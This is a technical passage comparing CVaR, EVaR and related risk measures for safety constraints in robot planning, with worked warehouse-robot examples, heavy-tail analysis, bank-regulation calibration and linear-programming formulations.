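For common distributions, CVaR and EVaR can be computed from formulas, without numerical minimisation. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) derive the CVaR formulas in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, and Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024) derive the EVaR formulas in *Properties of the Entropic Risk Measure EVaR in Relation to Selected Distributions*. Both papers use a confidence level, which the table converts to the tail level α. Here z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function.

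| Cost | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean μ, standard deviation σ | μ + σφ(z)/α | μ + σ√(2 ln(1/α)) |
| Exponential, mean m | m(1 + ln(1/α)) | m·w, where w > 1 solves w − ln w = 1 + ln(1/α) |
| Lognormal, mean m, standard deviation s of the logarithm | (m/α)·Φ(s − z) | infinite |
| Pareto, mean m, tail index a > 1 | m·α^(−1/a) | infinite |

Mishura and colleagues write w for the exponential distribution with the Lambert function, which inverts y·exp(y) and comes with most mathematical software. In their paper, α is a confidence level in the EVaR formulas but a tail mass in the definition of VaR just before them, which can mislead readers who compare the measures. Norton and colleagues group the Pareto distribution with the "exponentially tailed" ones. That is wrong for this purpose, because the probability that a Pareto cost exceeds x is proportional to x^(−a), which falls far more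 slowly than any exponential.

At α = 0.05 the measures come out as follows.

| Cost | Expectation | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1 with probability 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Loss of 1 with probability 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.26 |
| Standard normal | 0 | 2.06 | 2.45 |
| Poisson count, mean 1 | 1 | 3.47 | 4.32 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.74 |
| Lognormal, mean 1, s = 1 | 1 | 5.19 | infinite |
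| Pareto, mean 1, a = 3 | 1 | 2.71 | infinite |

The first row is the collision indicator from the previous section. Its EVaR of 0.77 is the collision probability at which the KL divergence reaches its limit of ln 20 = 3.0. For the normal row, z = 1.645 and φ(z) = 0.103 give a CVaR of 0.103/0.05 = 2.06, and the EVaR is √(2·3.00) = 2.45. For the exponential, E[exp(tX)] is 1/(1 − t) when t is below 1 and infinite otherwise, so the EVaR is the minimum of (ln 20 − ln(1 − t))/t, which is 5.74 at t = 0.826.

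EVaR is 1.2 times CVaR for the normal, 1.4 times for the exponential and 3.8 times for the loss with probability 0.01. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, point out that the worst case under KL divergence, which attains the EVaR, is another normal for a normal model and another exponential for an exponential model. Here the first is the same bell curve moved 2.45 to the right, and the second has a mean of 5.74. Moving either one further would put more weight on costs that the model makes rapidly less likely, which would quickly exceed the KL allowance. The rare loss has all its damage at a single point, so the worst case only has to raise the probability of that point. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 would take a KL divergence of ln 100 = 4.6, and the allowance of 3.0 is enough for most of that increase. CVaR can raise the probability by at most a factor of 20, however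 large the loss is.

The ratio of EVaR to CVaR grows as the loss gets rarer. For the one-in-a-million loss, EVaR is about 13,000 times CVaR. Making the loss one in a billion divides CVaR by a thousand but only lowers EVaR from 0.26 to 0.17. Whether that is sensible depends on how much the planner trusts the small probability. One that comes from counting atoms deserves more trust than one that comes from a fitted curve. If it comes from a fitted curve, it seems reasonable not to let it erase the risk, though 0.17 is still a lot of risk for a loss that is so unlikely under the model.

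### When EVaR is infinite

The last two rows show how much the measures can disagree. At α = 0.05, the Pareto cost with a = 3 has a lower CVaR than the exponential cost, 2.71 against 4.00. Under an EVaR constraint, the exponential cost is acceptable if the limit is at least 5.74, while the Pareto cost is not acceptable at any limit. Both verdicts are defensible. When α falls below about 0.0033, or one outcome in 300, the Pareto cost has the higher CVaR, and the gap grows as α decreases. A planner using a CVaR constraint at 5 percent would not see this reversal.

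Loosening the tail level doesn't make an infinite EVaR finite. Kruse and colleagues prove that, as far as tails go, a small KL ball around a model contains everything that a large one does. If the model is lognormal or Pareto, even an arbitrarily small ball contains distributions with an infinite mean, so the EVaR is infinite at α = 0.95 just as at α = 0.05. A tiny share of heavy-tailed outcomes has the same effect. If a robot's trip costs nothing with probability 0.999999 and otherwise leads to a Pareto-distributed claim for damages, its EVaR is infinite. A light-tailed number of accidents doesn't prevent this either. Mishura and colleagues consider the sum of a Poisson number of independent losses. Its moment-generating function is exp(λ(m(t) − 1)), where λ is the mean number of losses and m(t) is the moment-generating function of one loss, so it is infinite whenever m(t) is.

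Kruse and colleagues consider KL divergence suitable for exponential or lighter tails, but too permissive for heavier ones. Their numerical example comes from space safety, where researchers model solar flares with Weibull distributions. A Weibull cost exceeds x with probability exp(−(x/λ)^k), and its moment-generating function is infinite for every positive t when k is below 1. The fitted parameters are k = 0.4015 and λ = 0.6821, which give a mean of 2.2 and, at level 0.05, a VaR of 10.5 and a CVaR of 24.2. The EVaR is therefore infinite, so no amount of shielding that only scales the exposure down could bring a spacecraft within an EVaR limit.

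Capping a cost makes its EVaR finite, but the EVaR then depends heavily on the cap. A real cost may have an upper limit, since a warehouse robot, for example, can't do more damage than the warehouse is worth. Suppose the Pareto cost above stops at 100. By monotonicity, its EVaR is at least that of a loss of 100 that occurs whenever the original cost exceeds 100, which is 23.5. With a cap of 1,000, the EVaR is at least 156. The CVaR is 2.71 in both cases. Kruse and colleagues call the level of truncation "somewhat arbitrary", and if EVaR is in the constraint, that choice may matter more than anything the planner knows about ordinary damage. The cap should therefore be based on something physical, such as the robot's top speed and weight, and not chosen just to make the EVaR finite.

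The Rényi family, which contains both CVaR and EVaR, offers a compromise. Pichler and Schlotter show that each measure of order q above 1 is finite for every cost with a finite moment of order q/(q − 1). At q = 2 this requires only a finite variance. For the Pareto cost with a = 3, that measure is 3.42, which is above the CVaR of 2.71 but finite. A lognormal cost has finite moments of every order, so the measure is finite for any q above 1. *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026) recommends building on this family in finance, where heavy tails are common. Kruse and colleagues instead construct new divergences with a parameter that fixes which moments the alternative distributions must have. Both approaches require a decision about how heavy a tail is plausible, which EVaR does not.

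CVaR's worst-case distribution is the model's own tail, scaled up, so, as Kruse and colleagues put it, the worst case "always inherits its tail behavior". If the planner fits a normal distribution to a cost that follows a power law, CVaR doesn't protect against that mistake. EVaR offers some protection, because the distributions at a finite KL divergence from an exponential model include nearly all those with a finite mean, even power laws. EVaR is therefore most useful when the planner believes the tail is light but isn't sure, and useless when the planner knows it is heavy.

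Finding out which case applies is harder than the tidy classes suggest. The usual tool is the generalised Pareto distribution, which extreme value theory recommends for the excess of a cost over a high threshold. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits it to extreme safety costs during training and then constrains an extreme quantile, on the ground that a limit on the expected cost allows frequent violations. The distribution has a shape parameter ξ:

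| Shape ξ | Tail of the cost | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | bounded | finite | finite |
| 0 | exponential | finite | finite |
| between 0 and 1 | power law with index 1/ξ | finite | infinite |
| 1 or more | power law without a mean | infinite | infinite |

An estimate of ξ clearly above 0 is therefore a good reason not to use EVaR. An estimate near 0 is only weak evidence that EVaR is finite, because the excesses of lognormal costs, and of Weibull costs with k below 1, also approach ξ = 0 as the threshold rises, even though their EVaR is infinite. Kruse and colleagues warn that limited data rarely rules out one heavy-tailed model in favour of another. The EVaR estimate won't reveal an infinite EVaR either, since any finite sample gives a finite number. A physical argument that the cost has a modest upper bound is better support for using EVaR than a good fit.

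### Improving the ordinary outcomes

Changing outcomes below the VaR does not affect CVaR as long as they stay below it. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, proves this for every measure that is a weighted average of VaRs at levels up to α. By contrast, Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti prove that EVaR has a property they call strong monotonicity. If one cost is never lower than another and sometimes higher, and its worst case is also higher or both worst cases are infinite, then its EVaR is strictly higher. Ordinary monotonicity guarantees only that its EVaR is no lower.

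Their example, from the previous section, improves every outcome below the VaR by a constant M. For a standard normal cost at α = 0.05, the EVaR falls from 2.45 to 2.31 when M = 1 and to 2.12 when M = 10. Anybody would prefer the improved cost, but its CVaR stays at 2.06.

The same thing can happen in the other direction, which matters more for safety. If the warehouse robot scraped the pillar on every trip that now goes smoothly, the CVaR would still be 46, so a robot that damages itself on every trip would meet a CVaR limit of 50. The EVaR would rise from 86.7 to 87.9 and the expectation from 2.8 to 11.8.

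These figures also suggest that strong monotonicity isn't enough reason to put EVaR in a constraint. The constant scraping raises EVaR by little more than one percent, which few limits would be set finely enough to catch, while it quadruples the expectation. A planner who worries about routine damage does better to keep the CVaR constraint and add a second one on the expected cost, or to include routine damage in the objective alongside travel time.

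This property may also be undesirable in a safety constraint, because it can let better ordinary outcomes offset a worse tail. Compare two versions of the short path. In the first, an uneventful trip costs 9, perhaps because the robot wears out its tyres, and the crash probability is 0.020. In the second, an uneventful trip costs nothing and the crash probability is 0.021. Scrapes have the same probability in both. The first has a CVaR of 46 and an EVaR of 87.8, and the second a CVaR of 47.8 and an EVaR of 87.5. An EVaR limit between 87.5 and 87.8 would admit the robot that crashes more and reject the other. The effect is small, since it takes a saving of 900 dollars on nine trips in ten to offset one more crash per thousand trips. Still, someone who sets a limit on crashes may not want to allow any such trade.

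Strict monotonicity does help in an objective. If the planner is minimising risk and not just limiting it, CVaR leaves ties between plans that share a tail, and EVaR usually favours the better plan. It fails to do so when the worst outcome has probability α or more, because EVaR then equals the cost of that outcome. With a crash probability of 0.06, the robot's EVaR at α = 0.05 is 100 whether it scrapes the pillar daily or never. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti accordingly claim strict monotonicity only for costs that reach their worst case with probability below α.

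### Events that the model leaves out

If the planner's model gives an event probability zero, the event adds nothing to the expectation, the CVaR or the EVaR. The worst case ignores it too. For EVaR, this is because any Q in the envelope must have a finite KL divergence from P, and a Q that gives weight to an outcome with probability zero under P has an infinite one. No tail level, however cautious, includes such a Q. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, raise this as an objection to planning against KL sets in general.

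The objection is strongest when the model is a list of recorded costs, because the KL set then contains only reweightings of those records. If the true cost varies continuously, it takes any given recorded value with probability zero, so the true distribution is never in the set, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) observe in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. EVaR therefore protects only against errors in the weights on the recorded costs, although it is often presented as protection against errors in the model.

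The model above leaves out the possibility that the warehouse robot injures a person who steps out from behind the pillar. Suppose such an injury costs 100,000 in the units of the example, or ten million dollars. If the planner adds it with a probability of one in a million, taken from the probability of uneventful trips, the expectation rises from 2.8 to 2.9, the CVaR at α = 0.05 from 46 to 48, and the EVaR from 86.7 to more than 25,000. With EVaR, then, the choice between "impossible" and "one in a million" can matter more than the rest of the model, and people tend to make it without much thought. Adding the event hardly changes the CVaR unless its probability is a fair fraction of α or the harm is enormous.

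Another remedy is to measure the distance between distributions in some way that allows new outcomes. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far it moves, so that shifting 0.1 of the probability by two metres costs 0.2. Deep Kumar Ganguly and Jan Křetínský, in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, compare these with KL divergence on a small problem with a cliff. An agent can end up in one of five states, and one of them is a catastrophe to which the model gives probability zero. Each set contains the distributions within 0.25 of the model. Ganguly and Křetínský work with values, where more is better. With the signs reversed, their results are:

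| Set of alternatives | Worst expected cost | Probability moved onto the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | −57.5 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 3.4 | 0 |
| Total variation | 217.5 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein | 345.0 | 0.40 |

The caption of their table says that only the Wasserstein set reaches the catastrophe, but the table shows that total variation reaches it too. The numbers are also not directly comparable, because a radius of 0.25 means something different for each distance. For KL divergence it corresponds to an EVaR at α = exp(−0.25) = 0.78, which is too lax for any safety planner to choose. At α = 0.05 the KL radius would be 3.0, and the worst expected cost would be higher than 3.4. The zero in the last column would not change, and it is the main finding. It matters most in Ganguly and Křetínský's setting, where an agent learns about its surroundings as it goes. As the agent becomes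 more confident, its model concentrates on safe outcomes, and the KL set can put less weight on the cliff.

They also show what kind of risk measure a Wasserstein set produces. With only two outcomes, one good and one catastrophic, a distance D apart, and a model probability p for the catastrophe, a set of radius ε lets that probability rise to p + ε/D. The worst expected cost is then exactly a CVaR, at the tail level

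$$\theta=\frac{p}{p+\varepsilon/D}.$$

With p = 0.01, D = 1 and ε = 0.04, the catastrophe's probability rises to 0.05 and θ is 0.2. With p = 0.001 and the same radius, it rises to 0.041 and θ is 0.024. The same Wasserstein radius therefore corresponds to a different tail level for each plan, and the level is more cautious when the modeled probability of catastrophe is lower. This happens because CVaR multiplies a small probability, while the Wasserstein set adds to it. The equality fails at p = 0, the case in the cliff example, because CVaR then equals the cost of the good outcome at every tail level, while the Wasserstein set still gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.04. It also fails for three or more outcomes, because the worst case then moves probability to nearby bad states.

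When the cost is unbounded, a Wasserstein set can greatly inflate the worst-case CVaR, because it can move a small amount of probability any distance as long as the probability times the distance stays within the radius. For a cost on the whole real line, a set of radius δ raises E[(X − z)⁺] by as much as δ, so the worst-case CVaR is the ordinary CVaR plus δ/α. With a standard normal cost and δ = 0.1, this raises the CVaR from 2.06 to 4.06 at α = 0.05, and from 3.37 to 103 at α = 0.001. Deo finds that the inflation is worse when the model's tail is lighter, which is awkward because planners hope for a light tail. Kruse and colleagues note that switching to the Wasserstein distance gives up some of the statistical justification for KL sets, but the result still makes sense when the model is crude, for instance when it puts a continuous quantity on a handful of points. A robot's list of possible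 accidents is usually that crude, and its costs are bounded, which limits how much the worst-case CVaR can grow.

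## Choosing the measure, the tail level and the limit

A planner whose cost has a finite EVaR must still set the measure, the tail level α and the limit d. The order of the measures determines which is stricter only when α and d stay the same, and a team that changes its measure often changes α and d too.

### What each constraint guarantees

Write F(ρ) for the set of plans that satisfy ρ(X) ≤ d at a given α. With the chance constraint included, these sets are nested:

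$$F(\text{EVaR})\ \subseteq\ F(\text{CVaR})\ \subseteq\ F(\text{VaR})\cap F(E).$$

Neither F(VaR), the set of plans that meet the chance constraint, nor F(E) contains the other. Akella and colleagues use the chain to show that, if the cost is minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, an EVaR of at most zero guarantees that the robot stays out of the obstacles with probability at least 1 − α.

For a cost that is never negative, each constraint also limits the probability of damage far above d. For any x larger than d,

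| Constraint | Guarantee on P(X ≥ x) |
|---|---|
| Expectation at most d | at most d/x |
| CVaR at most d | at most αd/x |
| EVaR at most d | at most α^(x/d) |

The expectation row is Markov's inequality. In the CVaR row, outcomes of x or more must fit inside the worst α share, because otherwise the VaR would be at least x, so they add at least x·P(X ≥ x)/α to the average over that share. The EVaR row rearranges the lower bound used earlier to show when EVaR is infinite. For the warehouse robot with α = 0.05 and d = 50, a crash costing 100 can have probability at most 0.5 under the expectation constraint, 0.025 under CVaR and 0.0025 under EVaR. Doubling the damage halves the guaranteed ceiling for the expectation and CVaR, but squares the ceiling for EVaR.

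### One collision, four permitted probabilities

Suppose X is 1 if the robot collides and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of a collision. Let α = 0.05 and d = 0.2. The expected cost is p, so the expectation constraint allows any p up to 0.2. The VaR is 0 when p is at most 0.05 and 1 when p is larger, so the chance constraint allows any p up to 0.05. The CVaR is p/0.05 when p is at most 0.05 and 1 when p is larger, so the CVaR constraint allows any p up to 0.01.

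For EVaR we need the p whose worst case, within a KL divergence of ln 20, is a collision probability of exactly 0.2:

$$0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{p}+0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{1-p}=\ln 20=2.996.$$

Because p turns out to be tiny, ln(1 − p) is practically zero. The equation reduces to 0.2·ln(1/p) = 2.996 + 0.500, so ln(1/p) = 17.48 and p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, or 2.6 collisions in 100 million trips. The answer depends heavily on the limit:

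| Limit d | Expectation | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.00063 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 3 × 10⁻¹³³ |

Near d = 1 the VaR, CVaR and EVaR constraints all allow a probability of about α. As the limit falls, the CVaR column shrinks in proportion to d. The EVaR column is roughly (cα)^(1/d), with c between 1/2 and 1, so halving the limit roughly squares the permitted probability. The bottom row has no physical meaning, although its limit of one hundredth of a collision looks modest. In that row the expectation constraint is also stricter than the chance constraint.

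Whether a collision probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per trip is sensibly cautious depends on how severe the collisions are. A fleet making ten million trips a year at that rate would have about one collision every four years. An operator could reasonably ask for that if a collision meant running over a pedestrian, but it would not be worth the cost if a collision meant a scratched bumper.

The constraint becomes infeasible when no useful plan has a low enough p. Suppose errors in the robot's position estimate give even the safest route to the shelf a collision probability of 1 in 10,000. That route has an EVaR of 0.40 at α = 0.05, so no route meets a limit of 0.2 and the robot stays where it is. The same route has a CVaR of 0.002. To let the robot move, the planner would have to raise the EVaR limit to 0.40 or the tail level to 0.26. An infeasible constraint at least makes the problem obvious.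 It is worse if the planner's model gives an untested probability of 10⁻⁸, because the plan then passes based on a number that would take more than a hundred million collision-free runs to confirm.

### Matching the levels

Someone moving from EVaR to CVaR could try to keep the same strictness by choosing a different α. For an exponential cost, the closed forms in the previous section make EVaR at level α equal to CVaR at level α′ = α/w, where w is the ratio of the EVaR to the mean. For α = 0.05 that is 0.05/5.74 = 0.0087. For a loss of 1 with probability 0.01, the EVaR is 0.77 and the CVaR is 0.01/α′, so α′ = 0.013. The same calculation for other costs, in both directions, gives:

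| Cost | CVaR level that matches EVaR at 0.05 | EVaR level that matches CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.019 | 0.12 |
| Exponential | 0.0087 | 0.20 |
| Loss with probability 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.65 |
| Loss with probability 0.000001 | 0.0000039 | 0.99996 |
| The robot's short path | 0.023 | 0.33 |
| Lognormal or Pareto | none | none |

So there is no general conversion, since the matching level depends on the shape of the cost.

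For a cost with two outcomes, the matching EVaR level has a closed form, although *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* says it has none. If the model gives the bad outcome probability p and the planner wants the EVaR of the bad outcome's indicator to equal q, the level is exp(−KL), where KL is the divergence of the two-outcome distribution with probability q from the one with probability p. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.2, the level is 0.65, as in the table.

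A limit on one measure can be converted into a limit on another when every plan's cost comes from the same one-parameter family. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* proves that EVaR rises with the mean within a one-parameter exponential family, such as yes/no losses, Poisson counts or exponential costs. (The paper says "strictly", but a yes/no loss with probability α or more always has an EVaR of 1.) An EVaR limit is then equivalent to a limit on the mean. For exponential costs at α = 0.05, EVaR ≤ d means a mean of at most d/5.74, and CVaR ≤ d means a mean of at most d/4.00, so the choice of measure only changes the divisor. The choice matters when the costs of different plans have differently shaped distributions, as with one route that has many scrapes and another that has rare crashes.

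### How bank regulators rematched a level

Banks had to make this kind of switch when their regulators replaced VaR with CVaR, which finance usually calls expected shortfall. The old rule used VaR at 99 percent confidence, a tail level of 0.01. Keeping that level would have raised every bank's figure, since CVaR is never below VaR at the same level. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed expected shortfall at 97.5 percent, a tail level of 0.025. The Committee wrote that this would give a "broadly similar level of risk capture", with generally more stable model output and often less sensitivity to extreme outliers. It confirmed the shift in its revised framework (Basel Committee, 2016). The current text, published by the Bank for International Settlements, still requires the 97.5th percentile and lets banks or their supervisors apply stricter standards.

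*Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (2022) works with a quantity that tests such a match. The "probability equivalent level of VaR and ES", or PELVE, is the number c by which one has to multiply the tail level of VaR to make CVaR come out the same. Basel's change amounts to c = 2.5. For several costs the exact figures are:

| Cost | VaR at 0.01 | CVaR at 0.025 | Exact multiplier c |
|---|---|---|---|
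| Standard normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.58 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.61 | 4.69 | 2.72 |
| Pareto, mean 1, tail index 3 | 3.09 | 3.42 | 3.38 |
| Loss of 1 with probability 0.005 | 0 | 0.20 | none |

For a normal cost the match is nearly perfect, whatever the mean and variance. For the Pareto cost the new rule requires about 11 percent more capital. Laudagé and Sass (2025), in *PELVE from a regulatory perspective*, show that for heavy-tailed losses with tail index γ the multiplier approaches (γ/(γ − 1))^γ as the VaR level shrinks. This limit is always above e ≈ 2.72 and falls towards it as the tail gets lighter.

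The last row matters most for safety. PELVE is finite only if the VaR is at least the expected cost. A rare collision has a VaR of 0 and a positive expected cost, so no CVaR level gives the same value as the VaR. A team replacing a chance constraint at 0.01 with a CVaR constraint therefore can't use the banks' factor of 2.5, which suits smooth losses, and has to decide again how much collision risk to accept.

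Laudagé and Sass study how a regulator should choose one tail level for many firms, a question that may arise for European insurers, who still use VaR, if their rules change. In a simulated market of six insurers with similar loss distributions, nearly every method of picking a common level gave about the same answer, and no insurer's reserves changed much. When some of the insurers had heavy-tailed distributions, the method mattered a great deal. Using the largest or smallest of the six multipliers forced or allowed some insurers to change their reserves drastically. For this mixed market, Laudagé and Sass recommend an average of the multipliers, or a weighted version of a method that minimises the squared changes in reserves. A safety agency that set one tail level for delivery drones and forklifts would have the same problem, since a level tuned to one kind of damage would be too strict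 or too lax for the other. Laudagé and Sass also mention a drawback of switching from VaR to expected shortfall, which can accept more extreme defaults.

### Is the expected cost enough?

A planner could object that the expectation makes every tail measure unnecessary. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, a decision maker whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions ranks options by the expected value of some function of the outcome. For costs, we can call that function the disutility. If hitting the pillar is worse than the repair bill suggests, perhaps because it closes the aisle for a day, the planner should give it a disutility of 1,000 instead of 100. The short path's expected disutility then rises from 2.8 to 20.8. On this view, the disutility already includes how bad a catastrophe is, so extra weight on the tail counts that severity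 twice.

The CVaR and EVaR constraints show what goes wrong, from this point of view. A plan meets the CVaR constraint exactly when some threshold z satisfies

$$E\big[(X-z)^+\big]\le\alpha(d-z),$$

and, apart from borderline cases, it meets the EVaR constraint exactly when some t above 0 satisfies

$$E\big[e^{tX}\big]\le\alpha\,e^{td}.$$

A CVaR constraint limits an expected hinge disutility with threshold z, and an EVaR constraint limits an expected exponential disutility with parameter t. Because z and t can differ between plans, the planner may judge different plans by different disutilities.

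CVaR can reverse its ranking of two options when a risk unrelated to the choice is added to both. Suppose route A has a 1 percent chance of a crash costing 100, and route B a 5 percent chance of a knock costing 25. At α = 0.05 their CVaRs are 20 and 25, so A looks safer. Now suppose that on 4 percent of days a falling load destroys the robot in the loading bay, at a cost of 100, before it sets out on either route. The CVaRs become 99.2 for A and 85 for B, so B looks safer. A has the lower expected cost in both cases, at 1 against 1.25 without the falling load and 4.96 against 5.20 with it.

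Majumdar and Pavone reject expected cost as a general measure for robots, though they accept it where the cost is known not to have a long tail. One of their reasons is that real cost functions are stand-ins. Engineers write down a repair bill or a count of speeding violations, then adjust the numbers until the robot behaves as they want, which Majumdar and Pavone call "cost function hacking". With d = 50, an expectation constraint allows the short path unless a crash is priced at more than 2,460, about 25 times the repair bill. Few people could say with confidence whether the right price is above or below 2,460. CVaR still requires a price for a crash, and under the same limit it rules out the short path once that price exceeds 110. Its advantage is that people can more easily discuss how bad the worst twentieth of trips may be on average.

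Another reply is that a deployment may happen only once. An owner whose robots make 10,000 independent trips will almost certainly pay an average bill between 2.4 and 3.2, so the expected bill of 2.8 describes the owner's situation well. Someone who sends one irreplaceable robot on one trip will pay 0, 10 or 100. The possibility of a single deployment is a good argument against limiting expected money, but not against limiting expected disutility, because the consistency conditions apply to single choices as well as repeated ones.

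The objection from model error is harder to dismiss, because using an expectation means treating the planner's probabilities as correct. Majumdar and Pavone point out that people in experiments avoid options whose probabilities they don't know, which the older expected utility theory can't explain. They also note that newer theories describe people as guarding against the worst of several distributions. This behavior doesn't show that a robot should do the same, and a defender of expectations would average over the possible crash probabilities. Still, an owner who can't say how likely each probability is, or a regulator who doesn't trust the owner's estimate, has a reason to check the plan against a whole set of distributions.

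Anyone who fully accepts expected utility theory should also doubt the constraint. It allows an expected cost of 49 without penalty and forbids one of 51, whereas maximizing expected utility means trading damage against travel time at every level of damage. Hard limits make most sense when the people who bear the damage, such as bystanders or an insurer, are not the people who gain from the speed.

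### CVaR or EVaR

CVaR's main advantage is that people can understand it. An operations manager can dispute a limit such as "the worst 5 percent of trips may cost 20 on average." CVaR is also the smallest law-invariant coherent upper bound on VaR, so among such bounds it rules out the fewest plans when it replaces a chance constraint.

CVaR is also easy to combine with the expectation, which is the CVaR at α = 1. Majumdar and Pavone show that the measures meeting all six of their axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, so a planner can put half the weight on the expectation and half on the CVaR at α = 0.05. For the short path this average is 24.4. It would rise to 28.9 if the robot scraped the pillar on every trip that now goes smoothly, while the CVaR at 0.05 alone would stay at 46. However, the average is harder to explain than a single CVaR.

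EVaR falls outside that class but comes close to it. Delbaen shows that EVaR is the largest value over a set of such averages, and that there is a smallest measure with comonotone additivity that never falls below EVaR. This measure equals EVaR on yes/no harms. For the robot's bill it is 87.9, against an EVaR of 86.7.

The argument for EVaR is that keeping it within d also keeps the expected cost within d for every distribution whose KL divergence from the model is at most ln(1/α). *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* explains that this fixed limit also distinguishes EVaR from the ERM, which allows any divergence but subtracts a penalty proportional to it. With the ERM, the planner therefore has to set a penalty rate instead of a maximum divergence. The KL limit also makes EVaR smooth, unlike CVaR, which puts a hard cap on how much any probability can grow. This smoothness can make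 large problems easier to solve.

The radius is hard to choose. At α = 0.05 it is 3.0, large enough to turn a collision probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ into 0.2. If the true probability were 0.2, the chance of 20 trips in a row without a collision would be about 1 percent. So if a robot has even a short collision-free test record, EVaR at 0.05 guards mostly against errors that the record has already made implausible. An α of 0.05 sounds natural as a share of bad trips, but it is an extreme setting for expressing distrust of a model. A radius that large makes sense if the robot will work somewhere quite unlike the test site, where the record counts for little.

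### Questions to settle, in order

1. Does the harm simply happen or not happen? If so, limit its probability directly. Every measure reduces to a limit on p in that case, and "at most 1 collision in 100 trips" is easier to check than an EVaR of at most 0.77 at level 0.05, which means the same thing.

2. Can somebody put a believable price on every outcome, including the worst, and are the probabilities well tested? Then limit the expected cost, or add it to the objective and drop the limit. Otherwise use a tail measure.

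3. Could the cost have a tail heavier than exponential? If it could, EVaR may be infinite, and CVaR is the better choice.

4. What might be wrong with the probabilities? If the planner trusts them and worries only about bad luck, CVaR is enough. If they could be wrong by large factors but the list of outcomes is complete, EVaR addresses that. If the list itself is incomplete, neither measure helps until somebody adds the missing event.

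5. How large should α be? For CVaR it is the share of trips that the owner wants to average over. It should be larger than the probability of the worst accident, because otherwise CVaR equals the worst case. For EVaR, start from a plausible error in the model, express it as a KL divergence r and set α = exp(−r).

6. Which plan would be only just acceptable? Compute the measure for that plan and use the result as d. Suppose the owner would just tolerate the short path if the crash probability were 0.005 instead of 0.02. At α = 0.05 that plan has a CVaR of 19 and an EVaR of 68.6, and those are the two limits. Copying one limit of 50 into both constraints would allow crash probabilities of 0.022 under CVaR and 0.00057 under EVaR, almost forty times apart.

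7. On which plan do the two calibrated constraints disagree? Take a path with the same scrapes, where the robot never hits the pillar but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing 300. Its CVaR is 15.8, within the limit of 19, but its EVaR is about 160, far above 68.6. An owner who would accept this path should use CVaR. An owner who would refuse it, perhaps because nobody really knows whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50, should use EVaR.

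8. Does any useful plan satisfy the constraint? If none does, the owner should decide openly whether to relax the limit or give up the task. Either calibrated limit rules out the short path as it stands, so the robot takes the long way, 40 seconds slower, until someone brings the crash probability down to 0.005.

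## Solving for a plan that meets the constraint

If the robot can choose its speed, it has more options than the two paths considered so far. Suppose the damage from a scrape or a crash is proportional to the energy of the impact, and so to the square of the speed, while their probabilities don't depend on speed. Let w be the square of the robot's speed on the short path, as a fraction of its value at full speed. The repair bill is then 0, 10w or 100w, and the trip takes 20/√w seconds. The planner chooses w once, before the trip, to minimize travel time while keeping the risk at most d = 30 at α = 0.05.

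All three measures are positively homogeneous, so this example can be solved by hand. The expected bill is 2.8w, the CVaR is 46w and the EVaR is 86.7w, so the largest permitted w is 1, 0.652 and 0.346 respectively, and the trip takes 20, 24.8 and 34.0 seconds. All three are faster than the long path, which takes 60 seconds. But a real plan may have hundreds of variables, and its cost may have thousands of possible values. Finding such a plan requires a solver, which works only if the constraint has a suitable form.

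### CVaR as linear inequalities

With the minimisation formula for CVaR, the solver can choose z together with the plan, since any z that brings the expression down to d is enough to meet the limit. The only awkward part is the hinge. For N scenarios with probabilities p_j and costs X_j(w), the planner adds one variable u_j per scenario to stand in for it:

$$z+\frac1\alpha\sum_{j=1}^N p_ju_j\le d,\qquad u_j\ge X_j(w)-z,\qquad u_j\ge 0.$$

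A u_j larger than the hinge only raises the left side, so the extra variables can't admit a plan that violates the constraint. For the robot the inequalities are

$$z+20\,(0.90u_1+0.08u_2+0.02u_3)\le 30,\quad u_1\ge -z,\quad u_2\ge 10w-z,\quad u_3\ge 100w-z,$$

with every u_j at least 0. The largest feasible w is 0.652. There z is 6.5, u₁ and u₂ are 0, and u₃ is 58.7, so the left side is 6.5 + 20·0.02·58.7 = 30. The solver has set z to the cost of a scrape, which is the VaR.

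If the costs and the objective are linear in the plan, the problem is a linear program, which solvers handle reliably. But with N sampled scenarios, it has N + 1 extra variables and 2N + 1 inequalities, so a million scenarios add about a million variables to a plan that may have only ten.

### EVaR as one smooth inequality

As noted earlier, and borderline cases aside, a plan meets the EVaR constraint when some t above 0 satisfies

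$$E\big[e^{t(X-d)}\big]\le\alpha.$$

At w = 0.346 the bill is 0, 3.46 or 34.6. With t = 0.168 the three terms of the expectation are 0.006, 0.001 and 0.043, which add up to 0.050, so the plan just meets the constraint.

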